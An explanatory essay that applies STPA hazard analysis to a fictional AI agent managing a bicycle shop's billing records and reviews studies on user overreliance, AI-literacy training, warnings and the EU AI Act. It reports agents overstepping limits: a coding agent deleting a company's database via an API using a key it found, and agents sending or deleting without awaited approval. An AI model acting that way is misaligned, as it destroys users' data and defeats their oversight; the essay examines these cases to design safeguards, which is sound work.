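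This reply is only partly convincing. Researchers can count people's mistakes, even though these mistakes are not random in the way that a worn bearing's failure is. Yan found that people who had to approve every action let through 40 per cent of the overreach. A company could use such a figure to decide which scenario to tackle first if its product and users were similar to those in the study, but it would need to check the figure after each redesign. STPA can help analysts choose what to measure, and meanwhile they can rank scenarios by the severity of the resulting losses.

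Phillips and colleagues object, more basically, that people do not control things the way machines do. A machine receives a signal, updates its process model and applies a rule, whereas a person has several goals at once, gets tired and wonders what other people will do. People also act in order to find things out. A lorry driver may go to a closed terminal to see whether it has reopened, and in a diagram this looks like the same mistake as missing the sign. Similarly, someone may give an AI agent a risky job to see what it can do. Such a person knows that their picture of the agent is incomplete, so warning them about this would not help much, but giving them a copy of their files to experiment on would.

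France noted that no internal algorithm can explain human decisions. Phillips and colleagues propose a fuller set of questions that starts with a person's goals and what their surroundings allow them to do. When they tried it on the lorry drivers, it produced ideas that France's questions had not, including the driver who goes to look. But they tested it on only one unsafe control action, and they concede that it takes more time and more knowledge of psychology than France's method, which she designed so that engineers could use it without that knowledge.

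## A worked hazard analysis of an AI agent in a small business

A fictional example, figures included, can show how the four steps of STPA fit together. The owner of a bicycle shop has no software training. He keeps 1,200 customer records, many of them duplicates, in an online billing service. Some customers pay $15 a month for a service plan, and this month he has 84 repair invoices to send. He connects an AI agent to the billing service and asks it to tidy the records and send the invoices.

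Similar products exist. Intuit's *QuickBooks Expands Connector in Claude and Plugin in ChatGPT* explains how to connect the accounting software QuickBooks to Claude or ChatGPT. Intuit says users can then create, update, send and delete invoices through conversation. With Anthropic's *Claude for Small Business*, the owner approves before anything "sends, posts, or pays". That list doesn't include deletion, so an owner would have to find out separately whether the agent asks before deleting something.

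### Losses, hazards and the system boundary

The owner wants to prevent three losses:

- The shop loses customer records that it needs.
- The shop or a customer loses money.
- A customer's private information reaches someone else.

Three hazards could lead to these losses.

| Hazard | State of the system | Possible losses |
|---|---|---|
| Missing record | The shop has no usable record of a current customer | Records, money |
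| Wrong invoice | An invoice with the wrong amount or recipient has left the shop | Money, privacy |
| Unbilled work | The shop has not billed for a repair within 30 days of finishing it | Money |

The hazards don't mention the agent, because a missing record is just as harmful if the owner deletes it by hand.

The system boundary contains what the owner and the agent's maker can change. This includes the agent, its permission system, its connection to the billing service, the shop's records and the way the owner works. Customers and their banks are outside the boundary, as is the billing service, which belongs to another company. The maker can't change how that service handles a deletion, but it can decide whether the agent can request one.

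A full analysis would consider more people. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, applied STPA to a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, using GPT-4o to suggest entries. They considered 20 types of stakeholder and identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2, though people still had to judge which ones mattered. For the bicycle shop, a wider search might add a former customer who wants her details erased. Keeping her record would then count as a harm, as losing a current customer's record already does.

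### The control structure

| Controller | Control actions | What the controller needs to know | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker | Chooses what the agent can do, sets default permissions, releases updates | What owners expect of the agent and where it goes wrong | Complaints, error reports, tests with users |
| The owner | Authorises, checks, stops | What the agent is about to do and whether he can undo it | Approval prompts, progress messages, the billing website |
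| The agent | Merges and deletes records, sends invoices | Which records belong to the same person and what each customer owes | Results from the billing service |

The maker is above the owner because it decides what he can control. He cannot block deletions, for example, if the maker provides no setting for it. The maker also controls the agent directly through updates, which can be unsafe. Hong and colleagues give the example of developers who install a newer language model without properly testing how it works with the rest of the software. For the shop, the maker might release an update that lets the agent delete records under a permission the owner gave when the agent could only edit them.

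In the table, the owner needs to know whether he can undo an action, but nothing in his feedback shows that a deletion by the agent may work differently from one he makes on the billing website. Anthropic's *What 1,000 small business owners taught us about AI* includes a question from real owners about access: "If I connect QuickBooks, what exactly can Claude see?" The bicycle shop's owner also needs to ask what the agent can change and whether he can undo those changes.

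### Unsafe control actions

The analysts now go through the owner's three control actions and consider each way in which they could be unsafe.

| Action | How it is unsafe | Unsafe control action in its true context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorise | Not given | The owner does not authorise the agent to send correct invoices when nobody else is sending them | Unbilled work |
| Authorise | Given | The owner authorises the deletion of a record when it is the shop's only record of a current customer and the deletion is permanent | Missing record |
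| Authorise | Too early | The owner authorises the invoices while a customer still has two records, each with a bill for the same repair | Wrong invoice |
| Authorise | Lasts too long | The owner leaves the permission to delete in place after the tidying, when the agent's next task involves current customers' records | Missing record |
| Check | Not given | The owner does not check a batch of invoices that contains a wrong amount | Wrong invoice |
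| Check | Given | The owner checks the invoices against last year's price list when prices have changed | Wrong invoice |
| Check | Too late | The owner checks the invoices after the agent has sent a wrong one | Wrong invoice |
| Check | Ends too soon | The owner checks the first 10 of 84 invoices when the wrong one comes later | Wrong invoice |
| Stop | Not given | The owner does not stop the agent while it is deleting current customers' records | Missing record |
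| Stop | Given | The owner stops the agent while it is sending correct invoices and some have not gone out | Unbilled work |
| Stop | Too late | The owner stops the agent after a wrong deletion has become permanent | Missing record |

"Stop" has no fourth row because it is a single command. If the agent had a pause button, the analysts would also have to consider a pause that ends too soon.

Checking only some of the invoices gives less protection than it may seem to. If exactly one of the 84 is wrong and is equally likely to be anywhere in the batch, the first 10 will include it only about 12 per cent of the time.

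The time limits depend on the software. *Delete a customer*, a page in the documentation for the billing service Chargebee, states that the service permanently deletes a customer a few minutes after receiving the request. An owner serving someone at the counter could easily miss that period. Permissions can also last longer than a user expects. According to Anthropic, choosing "don't ask again" for a typed command in Claude Code can save a rule for future sessions in the same project, whereas approval for file changes expires when the session ends.

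### A belief that deleted records can be restored

The analysts next explain what could lead an owner to take one of these actions, starting with the permanent deletion of a current customer's only record.

The owner believes that he can restore anything the agent deletes. On the billing website, deleted records stay in a bin for 30 days, and he has twice recovered one. But the agent deletes records through the service's API, a connection meant for other software, and those deletions bypass the bin. His belief is correct for the website, but he gets no feedback about how the agent deletes records. The agent's prompt reads "Delete 140 duplicate records?" and doesn't mention that they will bypass the bin.

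In the full loss scenario, John Marsh and his daughter Jo share an address, and both appear in the records as "J. Marsh". The agent includes Jo's record among the 140 duplicates. The owner approves the deletion without reading the list, because he expects to be able to reverse any mistake. The billing service permanently deletes Jo's record and cancels her service plan. Twenty-four days later she brings in her bicycle for a free service, and the owner can't find her record or her plan. The shop has lost her repair history, and it will lose her monthly payments unless she signs up again.

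The details are realistic. According to Stripe's *Delete a customer*, deleting a customer through the payment company's API cannot be undone and immediately cancels the customer's active subscriptions. It also removes their card details, so an owner with a backup of the customer list would still have to ask each customer for a card again.

A website and an API can also treat the same deletion differently. In April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small software company, in about nine seconds. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the founder described 30 hours of disruption. The database was on Railway, a hosting service. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but a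 deletion through its API took effect at once. The agent had used the API. Railway later recovered the data.

Another Railway customer had asked for help on the company's forum after losing data on 13 April. An employee replied in that thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that the 48-hour period covered only deletions made on the website. These users were working with databases, so they probably knew more about software than the owner of a bicycle shop would.

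### A belief that "ask me first" is an enforced limit

In another scenario, the owner has told the agent "Ask me first before you send anything" and believes that it cannot send an invoice until he answers, so he checks the invoices only after the agent has sent a wrong one.

He believes this because, for three months, the agent prepared the invoices and asked for his approval every time. An approval request that the language model happens to generate can look the same as one that the program requires. The feedback was correct, but it showed only that the agent had requested approval so far.

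This month, he has the agent tidy the records and send the invoices in one long conversation. The program drops his instruction when it summarises the conversation, as happened to Summer Yue. The agent sends all 84 invoices overnight, including one that bills a customer $900 for a $90 repair. The owner had meant to check the amounts when the agent asked him, so he doesn't see the mistake until morning. By then the customer's automatic payment has gone through, and she doesn't have enough left for her rent.

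Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that written instructions do not change what the program allows. On another page, it describes a user's standing instructions as "context, not enforced configuration". Both pages are for programmers, and a shop owner whose agent has always asked before acting has little reason to look for a similar warning.

### The same invoices with an owner who trusts too little

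Some owners instead trust the agent too little. Breeanna Whitehead, a consultant quoted in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), said that most people either trust agents too much or "micromanage every output". The handbook by Leveson and Thomas includes a comparable aviation case, in which a crew switches off a normally working brake control unit when the aircraft needs its anti-skid function.

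Suppose another bicycle shop has the same 84 invoices to send. Its owner uses a version of the agent that cannot send anything without her approval. She checks the invoices, finds no errors and approves them. As the agent sends each one, it marks the customer's record as "invoiced". Halfway through, she sees the message "41 customer records changed". She has read about agents that ignore instructions, so she thinks this one is altering her records, and she stops it.

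The other 43 customers receive no invoice. She means to send them by hand, but she isn't sure which invoices have gone out and is afraid of billing someone twice. After 30 days she still hasn't sent them. If the average invoice is $60, she has $2,580 unbilled.

Her unsafe control action was to stop an agent that was working correctly, after a true but vague message misled her. A warning that agents can ignore instructions might have led the first owner to check earlier, but it would have confirmed her suspicion. A clearer progress message would have helped her but not him, since he wasn't watching. Analysts who considered only his case might recommend a larger stop button, which would make her mistake easier to make.

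### Testing what owners believe

So far, the analysts have guessed what the owners believe. The maker can test these guesses by asking owners to predict what the agent will do and comparing their answers with what it does.

Suppose the maker recruits ten shop owners and writes eight cases, two of each type. One case might read, "You typed 'ask me first' at the start of a long conversation. The invoices are now ready. Will the agent ask before it sends them?" Each owner answers yes or no to every case without seeing the result. The maker then runs each case ten times on a copy of test records, because the agent may not do the same thing every time. This gives 20 predictions and 20 runs for each type.

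The gap is the percentage of predictions that were "yes" minus the percentage of runs in which the answer was yes. The maker words every question so that "yes" is the safer outcome, so a positive gap means that owners expect more protection than they get, and a negative gap means they expect less. The results below are invented.

| Type of case | Owners who predicted "yes" | Runs in which it was true | Gap in percentage points |
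|---|---|---|---|
| The owner can restore a record that the agent deleted | 16 of 20 (80%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | +80 |
| After a written instruction in a short conversation, the agent asks before sending | 18 of 20 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | −5 |
| After a written instruction in a long conversation, the agent asks before sending | 17 of 20 (85%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | +25 |
| With an enforced limit, the agent cannot send without approval | 14 of 20 (70%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | −30 |
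| All cases | 65 of 80 (81%) | 51 of 80 (64%) | +17.5 |

The overall gap of 17.5 points suggests that owners trust the agent somewhat too much, but the separate rows are more useful. Most owners are wrong about deletion, which supports the analysts' first guess. They have a good understanding of how written instructions work in short conversations, but they expect the same behaviour in long ones. Six of the 20 predictions about the enforced limit were too pessimistic, so it is also worth planning for owners who trust the agent too little.

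Even an average gap of zero can hide mistakes. If everyone expects the agent to ask in one case but not in another, and it does the reverse, the errors cancel out. The maker should therefore look at each case and each owner as well as the averages. A small number of runs can also miss a failure, since an agent that fails 14 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 20 runs in a row. To find out whether a limit is enforced, the maker should inspect the program meant to enforce it.

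*Neural Transparency* (2025) describes a similar test, in which 80 people predicted how strongly a chatbot would show traits such as empathy under their instructions. The researchers compared these predictions with measurements taken inside the model. People had some idea of how the traits would vary, but their estimates were significantly off for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They tended to overestimate desirable traits and underestimate undesirable ones. The maker of the bicycle shop's agent would compare predictions with the agent's actions, which matter more directly to an owner than internal measurements do.

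Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 1,250 people in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*. Participants saw political posts in the order chosen by one of 25 algorithms, then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. They did best when the algorithm used a single, familiar concept and applied it as they would themselves. When any of these conditions was missing, they did little better than chance, even with some very simple algorithms.

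The shop's owner and the agent apply the familiar concept of a "duplicate" differently. The agent matched the Marshes' initials and address, but the owner knows they are two people. The maker should therefore also ask owners to predict which records the agent will treat as duplicates. Good predictions would not show that owners can catch the agent's mistakes, because, as Popowski and colleagues note, predicting what an AI will do is a different task from detecting its errors.

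### Turning the scenarios into requirements

For the deleted record, reversing the unsafe control action gives the rule "The owner must not authorise the deletion of the shop's only record of a current customer when the deletion is permanent." The owner can't reliably follow this rule because he doesn't know that Jo's record is the only one or that the deletion is permanent. The analysts therefore look for a requirement that the tool or its maker can meet instead.

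| Scenario | Requirement | Who or what must meet it | Does it work if the belief stays wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted records | The agent can archive records but cannot delete them | The tool | Yes |
| Deleted records | The approval prompt states that a deletion is permanent | The tool | No, it works only by correcting the belief |
| "Ask me first" | A program outside the model blocks every invoice until the owner approves it | The tool | Yes, for invoices he has not approved |
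| "Ask me first" | The owner compares the total of the invoices with his repair book before he approves them | The owner | Yes, if he gets the chance to check and does so |
| Stopping a working agent | After a stop, the tool lists the unsent invoices and reminds the owner until she sends or cancels them | The tool | Yes |
| Stopping a working agent | Progress messages state what has changed, such as "marked as invoiced" | The tool | No, it works only by correcting the belief |
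| An update adds deletion | Existing permissions do not cover new operations, and the maker repeats the prediction test before release | The maker | Yes |

Some of these requirements make the owner's belief true. If the agent can archive records but not delete them, he can restore them. If the program blocks unapproved invoices, it enforces his instruction to "ask me first". The comparison with the repair book also depends on this block, because without it he may not see the invoices until they have been sent. The suspicious owner can still distrust the agent and send the remaining invoices herself, because the list shows her which ones they are.

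The owner could also keep a copy of his customer list, but he has little reason to if he believes he can restore any record, so the tool should save one automatically. The ban on deletion creates a problem for the former customer who wants the shop to erase her details, but the owner can delete her record himself on the billing website, where he sees one name at a time and has 30 days to undo the deletion.

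*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to enforce such requirements. It uses STPA to analyse an agent that reschedules meetings. In its example, someone books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent reveals this in an email to a colleague whose meeting has to move. Rules outside the agent would block some actions, require others, allow safe ones without confirmation and make the rest depend on the user's approval. For the bicycle shop, the rules would block deletion, require a saved copy before any merge, and let the agent draft invoices but send them only after the owner confirms.

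Doshi and colleagues described their system in a formal language and had a computer search for sequences of actions that would leak private information. The search quickly found some without the rules but found none with them. They tested a simplified model, not a finished product. The method also depends on correct labels, because a program that recognises the operation "delete" may not detect that the name J. Marsh refers to two people.

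A rule can also block one way of taking an action but miss another. Anthropic warns that a rule against a typed command isn't a security boundary, because it may not match the same program invoked in a different form. In the PocketOS case, the agent found a key stored on the user's computer that gave access to the whole account. So blocking the bicycle shop's agent from deleting data would not be enough if the computer also held a key that allowed deletion.

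A protection in the billing service would cover every route. Railway added one after the PocketOS incident. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), deletions through its API can now also be undone for 48 hours. That may be long enough for a company whose software stops working at once, but the bicycle shop took 24 days to discover that Jo's record was missing. The shop's analysts would have to base the recovery period on how long the owner might take to notice a missing record.

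The block on sending would give the owner a chance to find the mistake in the $900 invoice but would not correct it. He might approve the batch without reading it, just as many of Yan's participants approved actions they had not requested. Comparing one total with his repair book takes less effort than reading 84 invoices and would show a difference of $810.

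## Whether explaining the tool makes users safer

The maker of the bicycle shop's agent could teach the owner how the agent works instead of changing the software. This would correct the owner's wrong belief directly, and understanding how adaptive cruise control works seems to help drivers who use it. But when Rismani and colleagues explained an AI writing assistant to people, those who received the fuller explanation made more mistakes.

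### The writing-assistant experiment

Rismani and colleagues recruited 48 people who had written cover letters before but knew little about AI writing assistants. Each had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job at a fictional company, using a modified version of CoAuthor, an open-source writing program. When a writer pressed Tab, a language model offered up to five ways to continue the text. The writer could insert one, edit it or ignore them all, and could type instructions such as "use positive language" into a separate box.

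Before writing, each participant watched one of two randomly assigned videos. A four-minute video explained how to use the program, to give people a functional model. A nine-minute video covered the same material but also explained how the program worked, to give people a structural model. Viewers of the longer video learned that a language model generates a list of suggestions, that the program filters this list, and that the text already in the letter affects what the model suggests next.

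The researchers altered the program so that two of every five suggestions contained a grammar or spelling mistake. They chose this kind of mistake because it is easy to fix and people seldom disagree about it.

The longer video improved people's understanding. Its viewers answered an average of 6.1 out of 7 quiz questions correctly, compared with 5.2 for the other group. The researchers expected the longer video's viewers to steer the tool more deliberately and write better letters.

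| | Shorter video | Longer video |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted per request | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Share of the letter that the writer typed | 61% | 58% |
| Share of accepted suggestions that contained a planted error | 15% | 23% |
| Accepted suggestions with an error, per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Rating of how easy the program was to use, out of 5 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the five measures of control, which included how often people requested, accepted and edited suggestions. But Grammarly, an automatic writing checker, found more errors per word in the letters of people who had watched the longer video. The group averages differed by about two-thirds of the typical spread within a group (d = 0.67). Human raters found no significant difference in the letters' relevance, flow or tone.

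Rismani and colleagues suggest, as a possible interpretation, that understanding the tool may have led people to trust it too much, but some of the data do not fit this well. Participants in both groups noticed the mistakes. When asked whether the suggestions were error-free, those who had seen the longer video gave an average rating of only 2.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the others. If people had ignored errors when choosing suggestions, about 40 per cent of those they accepted would have contained one. The actual figures were 15 and 23 per cent, so both groups were avoiding errors to some extent. The group with the 23 per cent figure may have paid more attention to what a suggestion said than to its grammar, or may have sensibly cared more about finishing the letter than polishing it.

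### How strong the evidence is

Because each group had only 24 people, the estimated effect of 0.67 is imprecise, with an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.1 to 1.25. The researchers used a one-sided test, which is suitable only for a difference in the predicted direction, but they had predicted the opposite result. A two-sided test on the same figures gives a p-value of about 0.025, so the difference is still statistically significant.

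Native English speakers also made up 67 per cent of the group that saw the shorter video but only 42 per cent of the other. Grammarly counts every error in a letter, including those the writer made without the tool, so this imbalance could explain part of the result. When the researchers took native language into account, the groups no longer differed significantly in how many flawed suggestions they accepted. They did not report the same adjustment for errors in the finished letters. Native language had no significant effect by itself, but a study of 48 people could easily miss a real effect.

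The tests on accepted suggestions were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for running several of them, which makes a chance finding more likely. They did correct the tests on the ratings, after which the difference in ease of use was no longer significant.

A pilot study with eight people had found the opposite, with errors in 22 per cent of the suggestions that the functional group accepted and 11 per cent of those that the structural group accepted. A result from eight people cannot outweigh one from 48, but the reversal suggests that this measure varies a great deal between small samples.

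The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an old model, and its spelling mistakes were planted. Someone using a current model is more likely to see false statements in well-written prose, and the experiment did not test whether understanding the tool helps with those. The experiment is only weak evidence that explaining how a tool works does harm, but it is better evidence against a large benefit, at least for this video and this task.

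### Teaching how a tool works and where it fails

The longer video may have taught the wrong things. The researchers' list of its contents covers how the program produces suggestions and how the user can influence them, but not when suggestions go wrong. Knowing that a language model predicts likely words gives a writer little reason to expect bad grammar. Viewers who heard that the program filters its suggestions may even have assumed that it checked their quality, although the filter removed only duplicates and blocked content. The list also omits the step that deliberately added the errors, so someone who remembered the whole video would still have had an incomplete model of the program.

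An explanation is more useful when it tells people what to do differently. In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues gave 62 people access to AuPair, a music recommender that played songs by artists similar to one the user had named. Everyone received a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. A randomly chosen half spent another 15 minutes learning how AuPair worked, including how it used descriptions of artists' music to decide which artists were similar. Participants then used AuPair as they liked for several days.

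The researchers asked participants which action would best make a station play a certain kind of music. People given the longer tutorial did better at both the start and the end of the study. Neither group's average score changed significantly in between, so people apparently learned little about how AuPair worked by using it. Those whose understanding improved most were also more likely to get AuPair to play what they wanted. This is only a correlation, and keen users may have both learned more and made more adjustments.

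AuPair's users judged songs by their own taste, so they could hear at once when it had chosen a bad one. The explanation then helped them work out which control to change. A letter writer first has to notice a flawed sentence, and knowing how the model predicts words doesn't show where the flaw is. Explanations may therefore help people steer a tool more than they help them catch its mistakes, though these two experiments differ in too many ways to prove it.

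### Training in AI literacy

Telling people about a tool's limits is not always enough either. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested this with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen read a text about how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 read only a general introduction. All 36 then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's real answers, four of which were wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

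Students who had read the full text accepted 49 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 56 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they rejected 37 per cent of the correct answers, compared with 19 per cent for the others. The text seems to have made them more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Whether extra suspicion is worthwhile depends on how often the tool is wrong. Taken at face value, these percentages mean that the text prevents 7.2 bad acceptances for every 100 wrong answers and causes 17.7 needless rejections for every 100 right ones. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the text helps only when the tool is wrong more than 71 per cent of the time. With a tool that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a bad acceptance would have to do about 22 times as much harm as a needless rejection, which may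 be true for a drug dose but not for a maths puzzle.

Students also gained little from rejecting a wrong answer if they could not solve the puzzle themselves. On one puzzle, 18 students rejected ChatGPT's wrong answer, but 17 of them then chose a different wrong answer. Puppart and Aru mention earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce overreliance, and their own study is too small to overturn those results.

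Longer training with practice has had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) examines a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Pupils learned how language models work and fail, and practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, then testing and revising it. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 pupils who had not attended used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

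Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 52 per cent of the incomplete prompts, while other pupils accepted 67 per cent. When workshop pupils accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the others. Their final answers were also slightly better, averaging 11.4 out of 20 rather than 10.3. Many people in Bean and colleagues' medical trial also left out important information, so similar training might help patients.

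The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Nobody knows whether the effects lasted longer than two days. The workshop also did not cover checking facts against outside sources, which Mery Caldass and Felicity Harber needed to do.

Another approach is to teach people which questions a particular model tends to get wrong. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5 for various exam questions, taught them its strengths and weaknesses, and then asked again. Eighteen of them became better at predicting when it would fail, and the average improvement was large (d = 0.88). There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come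 from seeing the questions twice. People's accuracy rose from 60 to 92 per cent for elementary mathematics but fell from 64 to 12 per cent for moral scenarios, apparently because they applied lessons that did not fit the questions.

An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues used the same lessons and found that they did not improve the answers people gave with the model's help. The two results are compatible, because someone can learn not to trust the model on a question and still be unable to answer it.

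These lessons may become less useful as models improve. Stringham and colleagues looked for school mathematics topics that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such topics, which accounted for 37.6 per cent of its errors. GPT-4o, a better model, had only one, which accounted for 11.2 per cent. A user who avoided GPT-4o for that topic would still encounter nearly nine-tenths of its errors.

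People's own reports are a poor way to judge whether training works. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who did a role-playing exercise about how developers train a model rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group did. But in Clerc and colleagues' study, pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI did not predict how well they solved the problems. Knowing about AI may even make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which more AI-literate people overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did.

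### Warnings and stated uncertainty

A warning is much cheaper than a workshop, but *The Transparency Trap* (2026) explains that it works only if people notice it, understand it and consider it relevant to their decision. A warning that appears under every answer doesn't help people identify which answers to check, and they may soon stop noticing it. Some may even take "this may be inaccurate or incomplete" as a sign that the tool is honest, and trust it more.

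More specific warnings can also fail to change what people do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. Some participants saw a warning about the chatbot's sycophancy, and some of these also read about the harm sycophancy can cause. The warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but did not change its influence on how right they felt or whether they intended to repair the relationship.

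General advice to be sceptical of AI may make users' decisions worse. *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, from the German research centre TRR 318, describes two experiments in which people classified images with help from an AI whose advice became less accurate over time. Encouraging people to distrust the AI tended to worsen their performance.

A tool can be more informative if it expresses doubt only about the answers it is less sure of. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which people were less likely to accept a wrong answer if it began with words such as "I'm not sure, but...", although the exact wording mattered. It also cites a study in which explanations made people trust both right and wrong answers more, whereas sources helped them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. But sources help only if people check them.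 Ryser and colleagues cite research in which people trusted answers with references even when the references were fabricated.

The main difficulty is conveying the model's uncertainty accurately. Ibrahim and colleagues note that developers still cannot measure this uncertainty reliably, and that training can make a model sound too sure because the people who rate its answers often prefer confident ones, whether or not they are correct. A tool that expresses doubt about too many correct answers can also cause the needless rejections seen among the Estonian students.

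### Measures that work even if the belief stays wrong

Other measures can protect users who still misunderstand the tool. In the cover letter experiment, Grammarly found errors after people had finished writing. If they could have run it before submitting their letters, it could have flagged many of the planted mistakes, whichever video they had watched.

Checks by another party work best when the checker makes different mistakes from the tool. If a tool gets 12 per cent of customs forms wrong and a checker catches 80 per cent of those errors, only 2.4 per cent of the forms will still be wrong. But if the checker is a similar AI model that misreads the same tariff codes, it may miss most of the errors. Human experts charge for their time, and a check can come too late, as it did for Felicity Harber.

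**Reversible actions** limit the damage when every check fails. The evidence comes mainly from individual cases, such as Nick Davidov's recovery of his wife's photographs. Backup copies take up storage, preserve information that someone may want erased, and cannot undo a leak of private information. Delaying an email can give the user time to cancel it, but it also slows urgent messages. People may take more risks if they know they can undo an action, which would reduce the benefit.

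**Enforced limits** keep working when the user is not paying attention, but they also block some useful actions. If 5 of an agent's next 100 actions were forbidden, a filter with the error rates Yan measured would let through fewer than one of them on average, but would also block about four permitted actions. A user who finds this annoying may turn the filter off.

For some tasks, the best limit may be not to offer the tool. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the questions people had to answer. Among participants with the AI, paying for accuracy raised the share of correct answers from 9 to 16 per cent, but people without it got 27 per cent right. Withholding a tool in such cases requires its maker to know which tasks it is bad at, which is difficult for a general chatbot because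 it can receive almost any request.

**Accurate reports of actions** are easier to provide than accurate estimates of uncertainty. An ordinary program can record which files an agent deleted and show the user the list, without relying on the model's description of what it did. Such a list could have reassured the second bicycle shop owner. Most evidence that such feedback matters comes from older systems, such as the flight simulator in Graz. The drawback is that users have more to read, and they may stop reading reports that rarely contain anything unexpected.

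Makers can also slow people down at important decisions, for example by adding an extra click, as Ibrahim and colleagues suggest. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists other methods researchers have tried, including delaying the AI's recommendation and asking people to make their own decision first. It also notes that people who use AI for writing want to work without interruption. Makers may therefore have to reserve these pauses for decisions with serious consequences.

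### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines training with requirements for the design of AI systems. It places duties on providers, which develop AI systems or have them developed, and on deployers, which use them for professional purposes, so someone who uses a chatbot privately is not a deployer.

Article 4 of the 2024 text requires providers and deployers to take measures to give their staff, and others who operate AI systems for them, sufficient AI literacy. A hospital would have to consider what its doctors need to know about a sepsis alert, but the article does not require anyone to train a patient who asks a chatbot about a headache.

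The Act sets stricter duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software that employers use to filter job applications. Under Article 13, the provider must supply instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority. An assistant that an applicant uses to write a cover letter would not normally be high-risk.

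In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments in a package called the Digital Omnibus. They would replace the companies' literacy duty with a duty on the Commission and national governments to encourage AI literacy. They would also postpone the high-risk requirements, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. The articles described above come from the 2024 text, so a company that needs to know its duties in December 2026 should check the current consolidated version for later amendments and start dates.

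Rismani and colleagues' experiment suggests that a company should not rely on a quiz to show that people can oversee a system. Participants who did better on the quiz accepted at least as many flawed suggestions as the others. To test oversight, the company would have to include some errors in the system's output and measure how often people catch them and how often they reject correct answers.

### Whether users or makers should be responsible

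One argument for placing more responsibility on users is that they know what they are using a tool for. A chatbot's maker may not know whether a paragraph is for a private letter or a court filing. Restrictions strict enough for a court filing would be a nuisance to someone writing a letter, and experienced users may reasonably object to losing a feature because others misuse it. Some precautions also take users little effort. Felicity Harber, for example, would have had to look up nine case names.

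Makers usually know more than users about how their tools fail, and they can protect every user with a single change. A two-hour workshop for a million people would take two million hours, and an update to the tool could then make some of the training obsolete. The NTSB took a similar view of BlueCruise and its drivers.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that educating users may have diminishing returns if a tool's design encourages them to rely on it too much. They don't think better design can replace education or regulation. But they point out that regulators need ways to measure overreliance, and that existing measures work poorly for long conversations and for personal advice, where there may be no single correct answer.

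Each party can take responsibility for what it knows and controls. The bicycle shop's owner knows that the two customers called J. Marsh are different people, while the tool's maker can ensure that deleting one of their records is reversible. It is reasonable to expect users to follow a rule such as "open every judgment before you cite it", because it tells them exactly what to do. An instruction to "use AI carefully" is much less helpful. The Estonian students became more cautious after reading about ChatGPT's limits, but much of that caution consisted of rejecting correct answers.
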